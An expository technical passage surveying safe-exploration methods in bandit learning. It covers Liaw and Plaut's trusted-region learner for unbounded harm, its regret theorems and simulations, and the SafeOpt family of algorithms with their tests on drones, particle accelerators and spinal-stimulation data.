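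The two reward functions were extremes. With a constant reward of 1, the policy works everywhere and the learner should always commit. With a reward of 1 − |x|, the policy helps only within a distance of 1 from the origin, and the harm grows without limit beyond that distance.

The trusted-region learner's three competitors were two fixed rules, always commit and always abstain, and Lipschitz UCB1, an optimistic algorithm that Slivkins describes for problems with inputs and rewards between 0 and 1. Lipschitz UCB1 divides the inputs into small cells and runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm UCB1 in each. UCB1 begins by trying every action once, so it commits on the first or second input to reach any cell, wherever the cell is.

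| Method | Constant reward, Gaussian | Constant reward, Cauchy | Falling reward, Gaussian | Falling reward, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always commit | No regret | No regret | Fails badly | Fails badly |
| Always abstain | Fails badly | Fails badly | Fails | Fails |
| Lipschitz UCB1 | Does well | Does well | Does well | Fails badly |
| Trusted-region learner | Does well | Does well | Does well | Does well |

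The fixed rules fail, and their losses can be calculated from the set-up. With a constant reward, always abstaining loses 1 in every round, or 500,000 over the longest run. With the falling reward, always abstaining loses only what the learner could have earned near the origin, about 88,000 with Gaussian inputs and 140,000 with Cauchy inputs. Always committing with the falling reward loses about 480,000 with Gaussian inputs, and its expected loss with Cauchy inputs is infinite.

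The trusted-region learner and Lipschitz UCB1 perform differently only in the case with falling reward and Cauchy inputs. UCB1 routinely commits in remote cells, where the trusted-region learner abstains. A single commit on an input beyond 100,000 loses about 100,000, which is most of what a learner would lose by abstaining for the whole run.

The Gaussian cases do not test the ball. Its radius at the longest horizon is 13.1, and the chance that any of 500,000 Gaussian inputs falls outside it is about 0.2%. Every decision in those runs therefore comes from the optimistic rule inside the bins, and unsurprisingly, two optimistic algorithms both do well. Liaw and Plaut also observe that far-off inputs are so rare in the Gaussian case that caution is unnecessary.

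About 4.8% of Cauchy inputs fall outside the ball. When the reward is constant, every abstention on these inputs is a mistake, and the learner loses about 24,000 in reward over the longest run without ever getting evidence that abstaining was unnecessary. When the reward falls with distance, the same abstentions lose no reward and prevent enormous losses.

In simulated runs of 500,000 rounds under the falling reward, the number of certified bins rose quickly and then levelled off, while the share of rounds in which the learner abstained became steady. The formulas suggest that the count levels off because bins just beyond a distance of 1, unlike those well beyond it, are not harmful enough to certify with the inputs they receive. By the end of such a run, the learner should typically still be committing out to a distance of about 1.4, although committing stops being worthwhile at 1. Committing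 between those distances loses at most about 0.4 per round.

### What the simulations leave untested

Liaw and Plaut offer the simulations as an aid to intuition and say that rigorous experimental validation is beyond the paper's scope. The simulations used synthetic inputs and no actual task policy. Both input distributions suited the algorithm because they were centred on the origin, which made the most familiar inputs also the most common. Deployed systems often face changed conditions in which most new cases are somewhat unfamiliar. Neither the simulations nor the theory covers inputs that drift over time.

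The learner appears to have been tested only on problems that satisfy its assumptions. Both reward functions satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, and the noise is the kind that the confidence radius allows for. A reward with a sudden jump inside the ball would be a harder test, as would a policy that works near the origin, fails in some middle range and works again further out.

One-dimensional inputs are also the easiest case for a method based on bins. With two-dimensional inputs, the same horizon of 500,000 inputs gives about 380,000 bins, or 1.3 inputs per bin if they are evenly spread. With three dimensions, it gives about 25 million bins. One commit is normally enough for certification only if the average reward is below about −10, so the learner would hardly ever certify anything in such a run. Unless the inputs were concentrated in a small area, it would behave much like a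 rule that always commits inside the ball and always abstains outside it. Most realistic descriptions of a patient or a traffic scene contain far more than three numbers.

The simulations would have been more informative if they had included a version of Lipschitz UCB1 that abstains outside the same ball. If the trusted-region learner's caution comes entirely from the ball, this version should perform about as well. The only competitor in the simulations with any protection against remote inputs is the one that always abstains, so the results show that some protection is necessary but not that this form of it is a good one.

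Liaw and Plaut planned to include another risk-sensitive algorithm but found none that allowed a like-for-like comparison, and work published since then has not obviously supplied one. Part of the difficulty is that "risk-sensitive" covers different aims. Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, study a learner that weighs probabilities the way people tend to. They compare a policy certain to save 200 lives with one that has a 35% chance of saving 600 and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves 210 lives on average, but a typical weighting treats the 35% chance as about 30%, which lowers the gamble's value to about 182, so the learner prefers the certain option. The trusted-region learner, by contrast, maximises average reward and is cautious only because its possible losses have no limit. Dey and colleagues' learner observes no inputs and assumes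 that all rewards lie within a known range, so it could not run on the Cauchy case without changes.

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, come closer. Their learner observes an input and then picks a dose between zero and full strength. It must keep the harm in each round below a threshold with high probability, and a dose of zero is always safe, like abstaining. But they assume that no input is further from the origin than a known limit and, at least in the main version, that benefit and harm are linear in the input. The learner uses the limit on distance to work out a safe first dose. Suppose the noise level is 1, the threshold is 1 and the permitted failure probability is 5%. If the average harm of a full dose is at most 10, the calculation allows a first dose with 8% of the full effect. If the average harm can be as high as 1,000, it allows 0.1%, and without any limit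 it allows no dose above zero.

That learner can experiment with small doses, which the trusted-region learner cannot do. In the model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, the noise shrinks with the dose, so the learner can divide the result by the dose and learn as much from a tiny dose as from a full one. In the model of Liaw and Plaut, the learner either commits fully or not at all, and it can make an experiment smaller only by running it closer to the origin.

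## What caution costs and where it cannot help

A learner that abstains on unfamiliar inputs avoids large losses on them but also gives up any reward it could have earned. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner without caution can have infinite expected regret, and that in some problems even a cautious learner cannot achieve sublinear regret. They also prove an upper bound on the trusted-region algorithm's regret that is sublinear for any fixed input distribution, but the bound is weak at realistic horizons and allows individual losses that many designers would not accept.

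### Committing on the first input

The theorem on the need for caution concerns input distributions whose average distance from the origin is infinite, such as the Cauchy distribution. In that distribution, distances between 10 and 100 contribute about 1.5 to the average, and each further factor of ten adds about 1.5 more, so the total grows without bound.

The proof is short:

1. Let the average reward for committing be f(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance of x from the origin and L is the Lipschitz constant. This function satisfies the model's assumptions: it is positive at the origin, never exceeds 1, and changes by at most L per unit of distance.
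2. Suppose the learner commits in round one whatever the input is. Abstaining would have earned 0, so its regret in that round is at least L‖x₁‖ − 1.
3. The expected regret of round one is therefore at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite.
4. Regret compares the learner with the best action in each round, so it cannot be negative in any later round. Nothing the learner does afterwards can reduce the total.

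The argument also covers a learner that commits in round one only with some fixed probability, and one that abstains for a fixed number of rounds before exploring. It applies to both because they explore without regard to how far away the input is.

Most runs of such a learner may still go well. With L = 1 and Cauchy inputs, half of first inputs lie within a distance of 1, where committing does no harm. Rare, enormous losses make the expectation infinite. If the average distance is finite, as it is for Gaussian inputs, the theorem does not apply.

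### When every input is far away

For the theorem on the limits of caution, Liaw and Plaut suppose that every input lies at distance T from the origin, where T is also the number of rounds. They compare two possible worlds:

- In the harmful world, f(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, so every commit earns 1 − LT on average.
- In the beneficial world, f(x) = 1 everywhere, so every commit earns 1.

The learner's knowledge that committing is beneficial at the origin is consistent with both worlds, because the Lipschitz condition allows the reward to fall by LT over a distance of T. Abstaining reveals nothing more, so the learner behaves the same way in both worlds until its first commit. The probability p that it ever commits is therefore the same in both.

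In the harmful world, the first commit costs LT − 1, so the expected regret is at least p(LT − 1). In the beneficial world, the learner abstains throughout with probability 1 − p and forgoes a reward of T, so the expected regret is at least (1 − p)T. The average over the two worlds is at least

½ [ p(LT − 1) + (1 − p)T ],

which is never less than half the smaller of LT − 1 and T. In at least one world, expected regret therefore grows in proportion to T. (The last line of the published proof multiplies by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0 for a learner that is certain to commit. The weighted average above avoids this problem, and the theorem stands.)

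The argument resembles the one for Heaven or Hell, although this learner has a safe default, a known good input and a fresh choice in every round. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, it can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to try committing, which gives an expected regret of about 5,000 in either world. With L = 100, its best choice is to try with a probability of about 1%, which gives an expected regret of about 9,900 in either world. That is hardly better than the regret from never committing, which is at most 10,000. Liaw and Plaut conclude that a learner in this position should always abstain.

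The theorem justifies only some of the algorithm's abstaining. The impossibility arises at distances comparable to T, but the trusted region ends at about ln T. Suppose L = 1, T = 1,000,000, and every input is at the same point, 100 from the origin. Committing once there loses less than 100 on average, and the learner could find out whether committing earns 1 in each remaining round. The trusted-region learner never commits there because its ball has a radius of 13.8, so it may miss a total reward of about 1,000,000.

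### Where the regret comes from

The impossibility in the last theorem depends on inputs that move outward as the planned run gets longer. For a fixed distribution, any given share of the inputs eventually falls inside the growing ball. Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret of their algorithm is then at most of order

(L + s²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

where n is the number of dimensions, s is the noise level, and P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T) is the probability that an input lies at least ln T from the origin.

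The proof adds up the losses from clearly harmful bins, borderline bins and inputs outside the ball. Let w be the width of a bin and R the greatest distance from the origin to any point in the trusted region. R is slightly more than ln T.

A clearly harmful bin has an average reward μ that is below zero by more than a small multiple of w. The learner needs on the order of s² ln T / μ² commits to certify it, and each commit loses at most 2|μ|, so the total loss in the bin is of order s² ln T / |μ|. Mildly harmful bins are therefore the expensive ones. Since |μ| is at least w in this group, no bin loses more than about s² ln T / w, apart from a smaller term for the first commit. The region contains at most about (R/w)^n bins, which makes the combined loss of order

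s² ln T · R^n / w^(n+1).

In borderline bins, whose averages are closer to zero, the learner may keep committing until the end of the run. Each commit loses at most a small multiple of w, and that multiple grows with L, so the total loss over T rounds is at most of order LwT.

Outside the ball, the learner forgoes at most 1 per round, or T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T) in expectation.

Finally, the confidence bounds may fail, with probability at most 1/T. When they do, the regret is at most T + LRT, so failures add at most 1 + LR to the expected regret.

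Narrower bins reduce the loss in borderline bins but increase the loss in clearly harmful ones, because there are more bins to test and harder distinctions to make. Without constants and logarithms, the two losses are equal when

w^(−(n+1)) = wT, so w = T^(−1/(n+2)).

At the balanced width, each loss is T^((n+1)/(n+2)). In one dimension with a million rounds, that width is 0.01 and each loss is 10,000. Bins ten times as narrow would reduce the borderline loss to 1,000 but increase the loss in clearly harmful bins to 1,000,000. If the bins were ten times as wide instead, the borderline loss would rise to 100,000 and the loss in clearly harmful bins would fall to 100.

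### How dimension slows learning

The table applies the rate to a run of a million rounds. The average regret leaves out constants, logarithms and the reward forgone outside the ball. The last column gives the logarithmic factor from the theorem.

| Dimensions n | Exponent of T | Average regret per round | Increase in T that halves the average | (ln T)^(n+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.01 | 8 times | 191 |
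| 2 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 16 times | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 4,096 times | about 3.5 trillion |

An average regret of 0.32 is a large loss, since the learner can earn at most 1 per round. Reducing it to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take 10²⁴ rounds. The learner has to gather evidence in each of the small cubes that fill a region, and the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

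A better algorithm would not remove the curse of dimensionality in the worst case. Slivkins proves a matching lower bound for learners that choose among actions under a Lipschitz condition, and *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) notes that a refined version carries over to problems with inputs. Access to a mentor does not remove the curse either. The learner of Plaut and colleagues can ask for help, but its regret bound still has the exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) in n dimensions, which is 3/4 in one dimension and 21/22 in ten. They attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover the space, and suggest that initial data could reduce that number considerably.

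The logarithms and constants in the bound are too large to ignore at realistic horizons. For one dimension, L = 1, s = 1 and a million rounds, with the same confidence-radius constant as in the earlier worked case, the explicit bound in the proof is about 990 million. A learner that never commits loses at most one million over the same rounds. In this example, the bound does not fall below that learner's maximum loss until the horizon exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

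In simulations, the algorithm does much better than the theorem guarantees. The proof allows for every bin reaching its maximum regret at the same time, which would take far more than a million inputs. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how regret grows over extremely long runs, but the evidence for using the algorithm on runs of practical length comes from the simulations.

### What abstaining outside the ball costs

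The forgone reward depends on how quickly distant inputs become rare. The table gives an illustrative value at a million rounds for each of three types of distribution that Liaw and Plaut consider.

| Inputs | Probability of a distance of at least r | Forgone reward | Example at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgaussian | at most exp(−cr²) | at most T · exp(−c(ln T)²), which goes to 0 | c = 0.1: 0.005 in total |
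| Subexponential | at most exp(−cr) | at most T^(1−c) | c = 0.5: 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round |
| Power law | about r^(−a) | about T / (ln T)^a | a = 1: 72,000 in total, or 0.07 per round |

For power-law inputs, the forgone reward is only weakly sublinear in the number of rounds. With a = 1, halving the average forgone reward per round requires squaring the number of rounds, for example from a million to a trillion. This assumes that committing would have earned the full reward of 1 at every distant input.

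With a larger ball, the learner would forgo less reward but would have more bins to test and could lose more in a single commit. The radius ln T is a compromise for designers who do not know the input distribution. It grows without limit, so the share of inputs outside the ball goes to zero for any fixed distribution, and it grows slowly enough to add only logarithmic factors to the losses inside the ball.

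Designers who know more about the inputs can choose a better radius and bin width. For power-law inputs, Liaw and Plaut suggest a radius that is a small power of T. In one dimension with a = 1, putting a radius of T^(1/4) and a bin width of T^(−1/4) into their proof makes every main term T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. At a million rounds, this would reduce the average forgone reward from 0.07 to 0.03, but the radius would grow from 14 to 32, which would increase the largest average loss that a single commit could cause.

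Much of this added regret comes from unlimited harm rather than from the rarity of distant inputs. *Contextual Bandits for Unbounded Context Distributions* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) also allows inputs at any distance, but assumes that no action is worse than the best one by more than a fixed amount. For one-dimensional Cauchy inputs, its better algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same as the worst-case rate for inputs in a limited range. The trusted-region algorithm's bound for the same Cauchy inputs is of order T / ln T.

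Zhao and colleagues' algorithm estimates an action's reward from the nearest inputs where the learner has tried it, and adds L times the distance to the furthest of these neighbours. An action with no nearby data therefore gets a high upper bound, so the learner tends to try it. Trying such an action could be ruinous in Liaw and Plaut's model.

Other methods with a safe default have regret bounds that depend on the default's slack, the margin by which it meets the safety requirement. Liaw and Plaut's bound depends instead on how often the learner encounters unfamiliar inputs.

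### What low expected regret leaves open

Plaut and colleagues raise the open problem of how a learner without a mentor can learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. They give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after a serious but nonfatal case of food poisoning. The trusted region is meant to allow only mistakes of that kind, but whether it does depends on the units of reward.

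With L = 1 and a million rounds, committing in the region can lose nearly 14 on average. Suppose a reward of 1 represents one patient's benefit from the drug and the designers count a death as −10. The region may then include patients whom the recommended dose would certainly kill, and the learner could try the dose on several of them before it certified their bin. The theorem still holds, because a loss of 10 is tiny compared with T. Subconstant regret, where total regret goes to zero, is a much stricter requirement.

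Expected regret also averages over runs. An expected regret of 10,000 over a million rounds could mean a steady loss of 0.01 per round, or a 1% chance of losing a million and a 99% chance of losing nothing.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies ordinary bandit algorithms whose expected regret over T rounds grows as slowly as possible, in proportion to ln T. For many common types of reward, the probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, for values of x up to a fraction of T. Over a million rounds, the chance of a regret above 100,000 is then very roughly one in 100,000, though the expected regret is far smaller. The most likely cause is that the best action gives poor rewards in its first few trials, after which the algorithm rarely uses it.

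For this reason, Panda and Agrawal (2026) call expected regret a coarse summary in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. In a clinical trial, a run with very high regret may mean that many patients receive the worse treatment. They also show that the 1/x pattern is not universal, because the property that produces it does not hold for the class of all reward distributions on a bounded range.

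Designers can make such runs rarer by accepting more regret in ordinary ones. Fan and Glynn show that doubling the amount of exploration reduces the probability that regret exceeds x from about 1/x to about 1/x² or less. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible trade-off. If designers accept expected regret of order √T instead of ln T, the probability of regret proportional to T can fall roughly as fast as exp(−√T). On a fixed problem, a learner given T in advance can also make moderately large regrets rarer than one without it.

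More exploration is a remedy only where the harm from each trial is limited, as in these bandit problems. In Liaw and Plaut's model, more trials on distant inputs would create the danger the learner is trying to avoid.

The proof also gives some protection in individual runs, which the expected-regret statement leaves out. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, all the confidence bounds hold and the total loss from commits stays within the limit derived above. Even if the bounds fail, the ball limits the average loss from any single commit to LR.

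Liaw and Plaut also acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed number of rounds T. A loss that wipes out the gains from a million perfect rounds is only a millionth of what the learner could earn in a trillion rounds. The model therefore suits financial losses better than deaths, since a patient's death is no less serious if the hospital plans to treat more patients. They suggest using trap states to model errors that no later success can repair.

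The guarantee also requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution. Among other things, this lets the proof multiply T by a single probability of landing outside the ball. If the share of inputs outside the ball rose from 1% to 50% during a run, the learner could forgo half the available reward in each round, and this loss could not have been predicted from the original distribution.

### Possible improvements

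Liaw and Plaut describe the reward lost on distant inputs as a consequence of caution. They do not expect to eliminate the dependence on dimension and distant inputs, but suggest additional assumptions that could improve the rates.

A margin condition limits how many inputs have a reward close to zero, so fewer inputs fall into borderline bins. Suppose the share of inputs with a reward within u of zero is proportional to u, as it is for evenly spread inputs when the reward is 1 − |x|. For inputs in a limited range, the total regret of the best algorithms compared by Zhao and colleagues then grows as the number of rounds to the power 1/3 in one dimension and 5/6 in ten. At a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 in one dimension, but only from 0.32 to 0.1 in ten. Zhao and colleagues assume limited harm, so these figures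 do not carry over directly to Liaw and Plaut's model.

The inputs may also have fewer effective dimensions than they appear to have. If ten measurements of a patient depend only on age and weight, the possible inputs form a two-dimensional surface, which takes far fewer bins to cover. Slivkins expresses this through the covering dimension, which measures how quickly the number of pieces needed to cover a space grows as the pieces shrink.

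The learner could also use bins of different sizes. Slivkins describes a "zooming" algorithm that starts with a coarse division of the possible actions and refines it only where rewards look high. It has the same worst-case rate as equal-sized bins but does better when only a small part of the space has rewards close to the best. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* describes an extension to problems with inputs. In the drug example, the learner would need narrow bins only near the line between patients who benefit and patients who do not, and could reject a group with an average reward of −10 using one wide bin. It would still need the ball to limit the loss from its first trial in each bin.

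Direct follow-ups that prove such improvements for unlimited harm are hard to find, but related work addresses two of the paper's other concerns. On trap states, *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) contains another proof based on two worlds, for planners that predict only the average result of an action. A risky shortcut has the same average result in both worlds, but in one it leads to an irreversible outcome with probability p. The planner must act the same way in both, so it loses time in at least one. If an attempt can last 100 steps, the shortcut takes 20 steps and p is 10%, the combined loss is at least 4 steps.

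*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) studies language-model agents that use real tools over many steps, where uncertainty can build up from one step to the next. It reports that these agents are safer when they can choose to quit.

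## Growing a set of actions proven safe

SafeOpt, the strict-rule algorithm of Sui and colleagues, starts with a few actions known to be safe and adds others once the data show that they are safe too, whereas Liaw and Plaut's trusted region never grows.

SafeOpt also has a different task from Liaw and Plaut's learner, which must deal with whichever input arrives. SafeOpt receives no inputs and chooses every experiment itself, such as which electrode setting to try next. Its goal is to finish with a very good action, so mediocre results along the way don't count against it if they are above the safety threshold.

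### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt needs a finite list of actions, a Gaussian process model of the reward f, a Lipschitz constant L, a safety threshold h and a seed set. An action x is safe if f(x) is at least h, so the reward also determines whether an action is safe.

For each action, the learner keeps a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x). At the start, a seed action's interval runs from h to infinity, and every other action's interval is unlimited in both directions. Each round then has five steps:

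1. The learner computes a new confidence interval for each action from the Gaussian process and keeps only the part that overlaps with the old interval.
2. It adds an action x′ to the safe set if some safe action x satisfies l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. It lists the possible maximisers. These are the safe actions whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound of any safe action.
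4. It lists the possible expanders. These are the safe actions x for which u(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside the safe set.
5. It takes the action with the widest interval on either list and observes a noisy reward.

Because of the overlap in step 1, intervals can shrink but never widen, so a certified action stays certified. Without the overlap, the confidence multiplier, which grows over the rounds, could push a certified action's lower bound back below the threshold.

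In step 4, the learner optimistically checks whether a trial of x could turn out well enough to certify a new action. This does not weaken the safety rule, because the learner uses the upper bound only to choose among actions that are already certified.

The learner can stop when no interval on either list is wider than a chosen accuracy ε. It then recommends the safe action with the highest lower bound.

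### Two expansions on a line

Suppose the actions are the settings 0 to 15 on a dial, with L = 1 and h = 0. The true rewards, which the learner does not know, are −0.5, 0.3, 1.2, 2.0, 2.6, 3.0, 2.4, 1.4, 0.4, −0.6, −0.2, 0.8, 1.8, 2.8, 3.8 and 4.5. The only seed is setting 3. The intervals below are made up for illustration.

At first, the learner can only take setting 3. Suppose trying it narrows setting 3's interval to between 1.5 and 2.5. Settings 2 and 4 are at a distance of 1, and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 is above the threshold, so the learner certifies both. Settings 1 and 5 are at a distance of 2, and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 is below the threshold, so they stay outside the safe set.

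For the second expansion, suppose the Gaussian process now gives intervals of 0.3 to 2.1 for setting 2 and 0.8 to 3.4 for setting 4. All three safe settings are possible maximisers and possible expanders. Setting 4 has the widest interval, so the learner tries it. If the trial narrows that interval to between 2.2 and 2.9, the learner can certify every setting within a distance of 2.2 from setting 4 as safe, which adds settings 5 and 6.

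The safe set now contains five settings:

| Setting | Interval | Width | Possible maximiser | Possible expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 1.8 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2.2 to 2.9 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.5 to 4.1 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |

Setting 2 cannot be the best, because its upper bound of 2.1 is below setting 4's lower bound of 2.2. It is still worth trying because a good result could certify setting 1. Setting 4 could be the best, but even a reward of 2.9 would not certify settings 1 or 7, which are both 3 away from it. The learner tries setting 6 next.

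### Why the goal is the best reachable action

Suppose the learner could measure rewards exactly. Setting 3 has a reward of 2.0, which certifies settings 1 to 5. Setting 5 has a reward of 3.0, which extends the safe set to setting 8. The set stops growing there, because the reward of 0.4 at setting 8 is too low to certify setting 9, and the reward of 0.3 at setting 1 is too low to certify setting 0. Settings 1 to 8 are the reachable set.

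With noisy rewards, the learner knows each reward only to within some error ε. Sui and colleagues therefore say that x′ is reachable in one step from a set S if some x in S satisfies

f(x) − ε − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

This rule is applied repeatedly until it adds nothing new. With ε = 0.5, the reachable set in the example shrinks to settings 2 to 7.

The best reachable setting is 5, with a reward of 3.0. Setting 15 is also safe and has a reward of 4.5, but the harmful settings 9 and 10 lie between them. More measurements would not help the learner reach setting 15, because even with perfect data from a safe setting x, it can certify only settings within a distance of f(x)/L from x, and that range always falls short of setting 9.

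From the Lipschitz condition alone, the learner cannot distinguish this dial from one on which settings 9 to 15 are all harmful, so any algorithm that takes only certified actions must stop in the same place. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best reachable action rather than the best action overall. When actions vary in two or more dimensions, the learner may get around a harmful area, but it cannot reach a safe area that is cut off on all sides.

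The reachable set also depends on the value the designers assume for L. If they set it to 2 in the example, the learner can reach only settings 2 to 7 even with exact measurements, although 1 and 8 are safe. The seed's reward must also be above h, or the learner cannot certify any other action.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that L is correct, that the designers know a limit on the function's RKHS norm, that the noise is bounded and that all the seeds are safe. With probability at least 1 − d, two things then hold together:

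- Every action the learner takes has a true average reward of at least h.
- From round t* onwards, the recommended action's reward is within ε of the best reward in the reachable set for accuracy ε.

The failure probability d covers the whole run, so d = 0.05 means at most a 5% chance that the learner ever takes an unsafe action or recommends a poor one after t*. However, the guarantee is about average rewards, and an action whose average is just above the threshold will often give individual results below it.

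The time t* is the smallest t for which

t / (βγ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε².

Here N is the number of actions reachable with exact measurements, γ is the information gain, β is the square of the confidence multiplier, and C depends on the noise. The factor N + 1 comes from dividing the run into stages in which the safe set does not change. Within a stage, the intervals of the possible expanders keep shrinking. Once they are all narrower than ε, either the safe set grows or it already contains everything reachable at accuracy ε. The set can grow at most N times, and the learner then needs one more stage to find the best action.

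Halving ε multiplies t* by at least four, and t* also grows with the number of reachable actions and the complexity of the function. The constants are so large that t* is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ rounds with 100 reachable actions, noise level 1, ε = 0.1, a norm limit of 2, d = 0.05 and γ fixed at 10. In a real run γ would grow, making t* larger still. The experiments described below used a few hundred trials at most. Although the safety guarantee applies from the first round, the evidence that SafeOpt finds good actions in a reasonable time comes from experiments.

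### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard optimistic algorithm that ignores safety, and Safe-UCB, which is GP-UCB restricted to certified actions. Safe-UCB therefore has no rule for deliberately expanding the safe set.

The first experiment used 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid. The safe algorithms were run on each function from 100 different random safe seeds, with 100 trials per run. Performance was measured as the gap between the best reachable reward and the best reward found so far. SafeOpt's gap was smaller on average than Safe-UCB's, because Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck. Its selection rule did not favor actions at the edge of the safe set with rewards barely above the threshold, even where better actions lay beyond them. Both safe algorithms very rarely took an action below the threshold, while GP-UCB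 took a number of them. GP-UCB also found rewards higher than any reachable one, because it could cross regions where rewards were below the threshold.

These functions matched SafeOpt's assumptions by design. The other two experiments replayed recorded real data, so the algorithm's choices never affected a person or an animal.

The second experiment used the MovieLens data set, which contains ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. Sui and colleagues used some users' ratings to model how ratings of different films are related, then simulated recommending films to the other users. The threshold was the average of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had already rated, and received the recorded rating as feedback. For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given the top rating of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, which included *The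 Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*, all scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, did not. Over runs of 300 recommendations, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB only very rarely suggested a film below the threshold, and SafeOpt reached slightly more films.

People choose which films to watch, so the films a user has rated probably include fewer bad ones than those a real recommender would choose from. The test may therefore have been easier than real use.

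The third experiment used recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, taken from 351 electrical stimulations with 126 different electrode configurations. A poor configuration can be painful and hold back recovery, so the algorithms had to keep muscle activity above a threshold. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, but GP-UCB soon tried configurations that fell below the threshold. Sui and colleagues had fitted the Gaussian process's kernel to these same recordings, so a learner starting on a new animal would need another source for the kernel.

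### Tests on a quadrotor and two particle accelerators

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot, a small Parrot drone with four rotors. The learner tuned two numbers that control how strongly the drone responds to its position and speed. In each trial, the drone moved one metre sideways, and the learner scored its flight over five seconds. The learner could choose from 10,000 combinations of these numbers, some of which would certainly have caused a crash.

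A Lipschitz constant is hard to choose in practice, so Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it from the algorithm. Their version certifies an action when the Gaussian process's own lower bound is above the threshold. To find possible expanders, it adds a hypothetical observation equal to an action's upper bound, recomputes the model, and checks whether this would certify any new actions.

The learner started from a stable but sluggish controller and made 30 flights, none with a controller that performed below the threshold. It kept its first few trials close to the starting point, then spread out to expand the safe set, and finally concentrated on the best area, where it found a controller with a fast, smooth response. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with an unstable controller, because the model's uncertainty was greatest there. Thirty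 flights without a failure are encouraging, but too few to show that failures are very rare. The theorem does not cover these flights, because the confidence multiplier was 2, far below what it requires.

A grid of 10,000 points is practical for two parameters, but a grid with 50 values for each of 16 parameters would have more than 10²⁷ points. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem of this size at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland. Its algorithm grows a safe set, as SafeOpt does, but searches along one line at a time. It first tries a few settings near the best one so far to find a promising direction, then searches in that direction. The version the paper recommends also limits each step to 10% of the allowed range, because the machine's control systems need time to adjust after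 a large change.

Their main tests were on the institute's high-intensity proton accelerator. The learner adjusted magnets to reduce the number of particles lost from the beam, since lost particles can damage the machine. It had to keep 224 signals, such as temperatures and local losses, within their limits. If a signal goes too far, a protection system shuts off the beam, so a failed experiment normally wastes time but doesn't damage equipment.

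The first test used a weak beam. Operators deliberately misadjusted five magnets, and the learner then tuned them. The safe methods reduced the losses without triggering a shutdown. Two methods without safety constraints triggered shutdowns, after 12 and 19 steps. CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method that also has no safety constraints, reduced the losses about as much as the safe methods and triggered no shutdown, but it exceeded a warning limit.

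The second test used the beam at full production strength and all 16 magnets in that part of the machine. The recommended version completed two runs without a shutdown. CMA-ES caused a shutdown after 50 steps, and another of the safe versions caused one after 110. For this test, Kirschner and colleagues used an earlier set-up that had no safety margin and combined the 224 signals into one by taking the largest. They suggest that a shutdown may have occurred because the combined signal changed too abruptly for the model, or because noise pushed a signal over its limit while its average was still just below it.

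The second explanation can hold even if the confidence bounds are correct, because the bounds apply only to averages. A safety margin helps with both problems. In the first test, the learner had to stay 10% below each limit. Kirschner and colleagues also ran the method on SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the same institute, and observed no beam losses during tuning.

### Spending fewer trials on the edge

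In many applications, safety and reward are different quantities. For example, a patient's comfort and the strength of a muscle response may have different scales, and doctors may measure them in different ways. Choosing the action with the widest confidence interval then makes little sense, because it compares uncertainty about one quantity with uncertainty about the other.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with StageOpt, an algorithm that separates the two tasks. It first spends a fixed number of trials expanding the safe set, always choosing the possible expander with the greatest uncertainty. It then runs an ordinary optimistic algorithm inside the set it has found. In a medical trial, doctors could ask patients only about comfort during the first stage. The second stage can use patients' comparisons between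 two treatments instead of numerical scores. The paper reports that in clinical tests of spinal cord stimulation, StageOpt explored a larger safe region and found a better stimulation strategy than expert physicians did.

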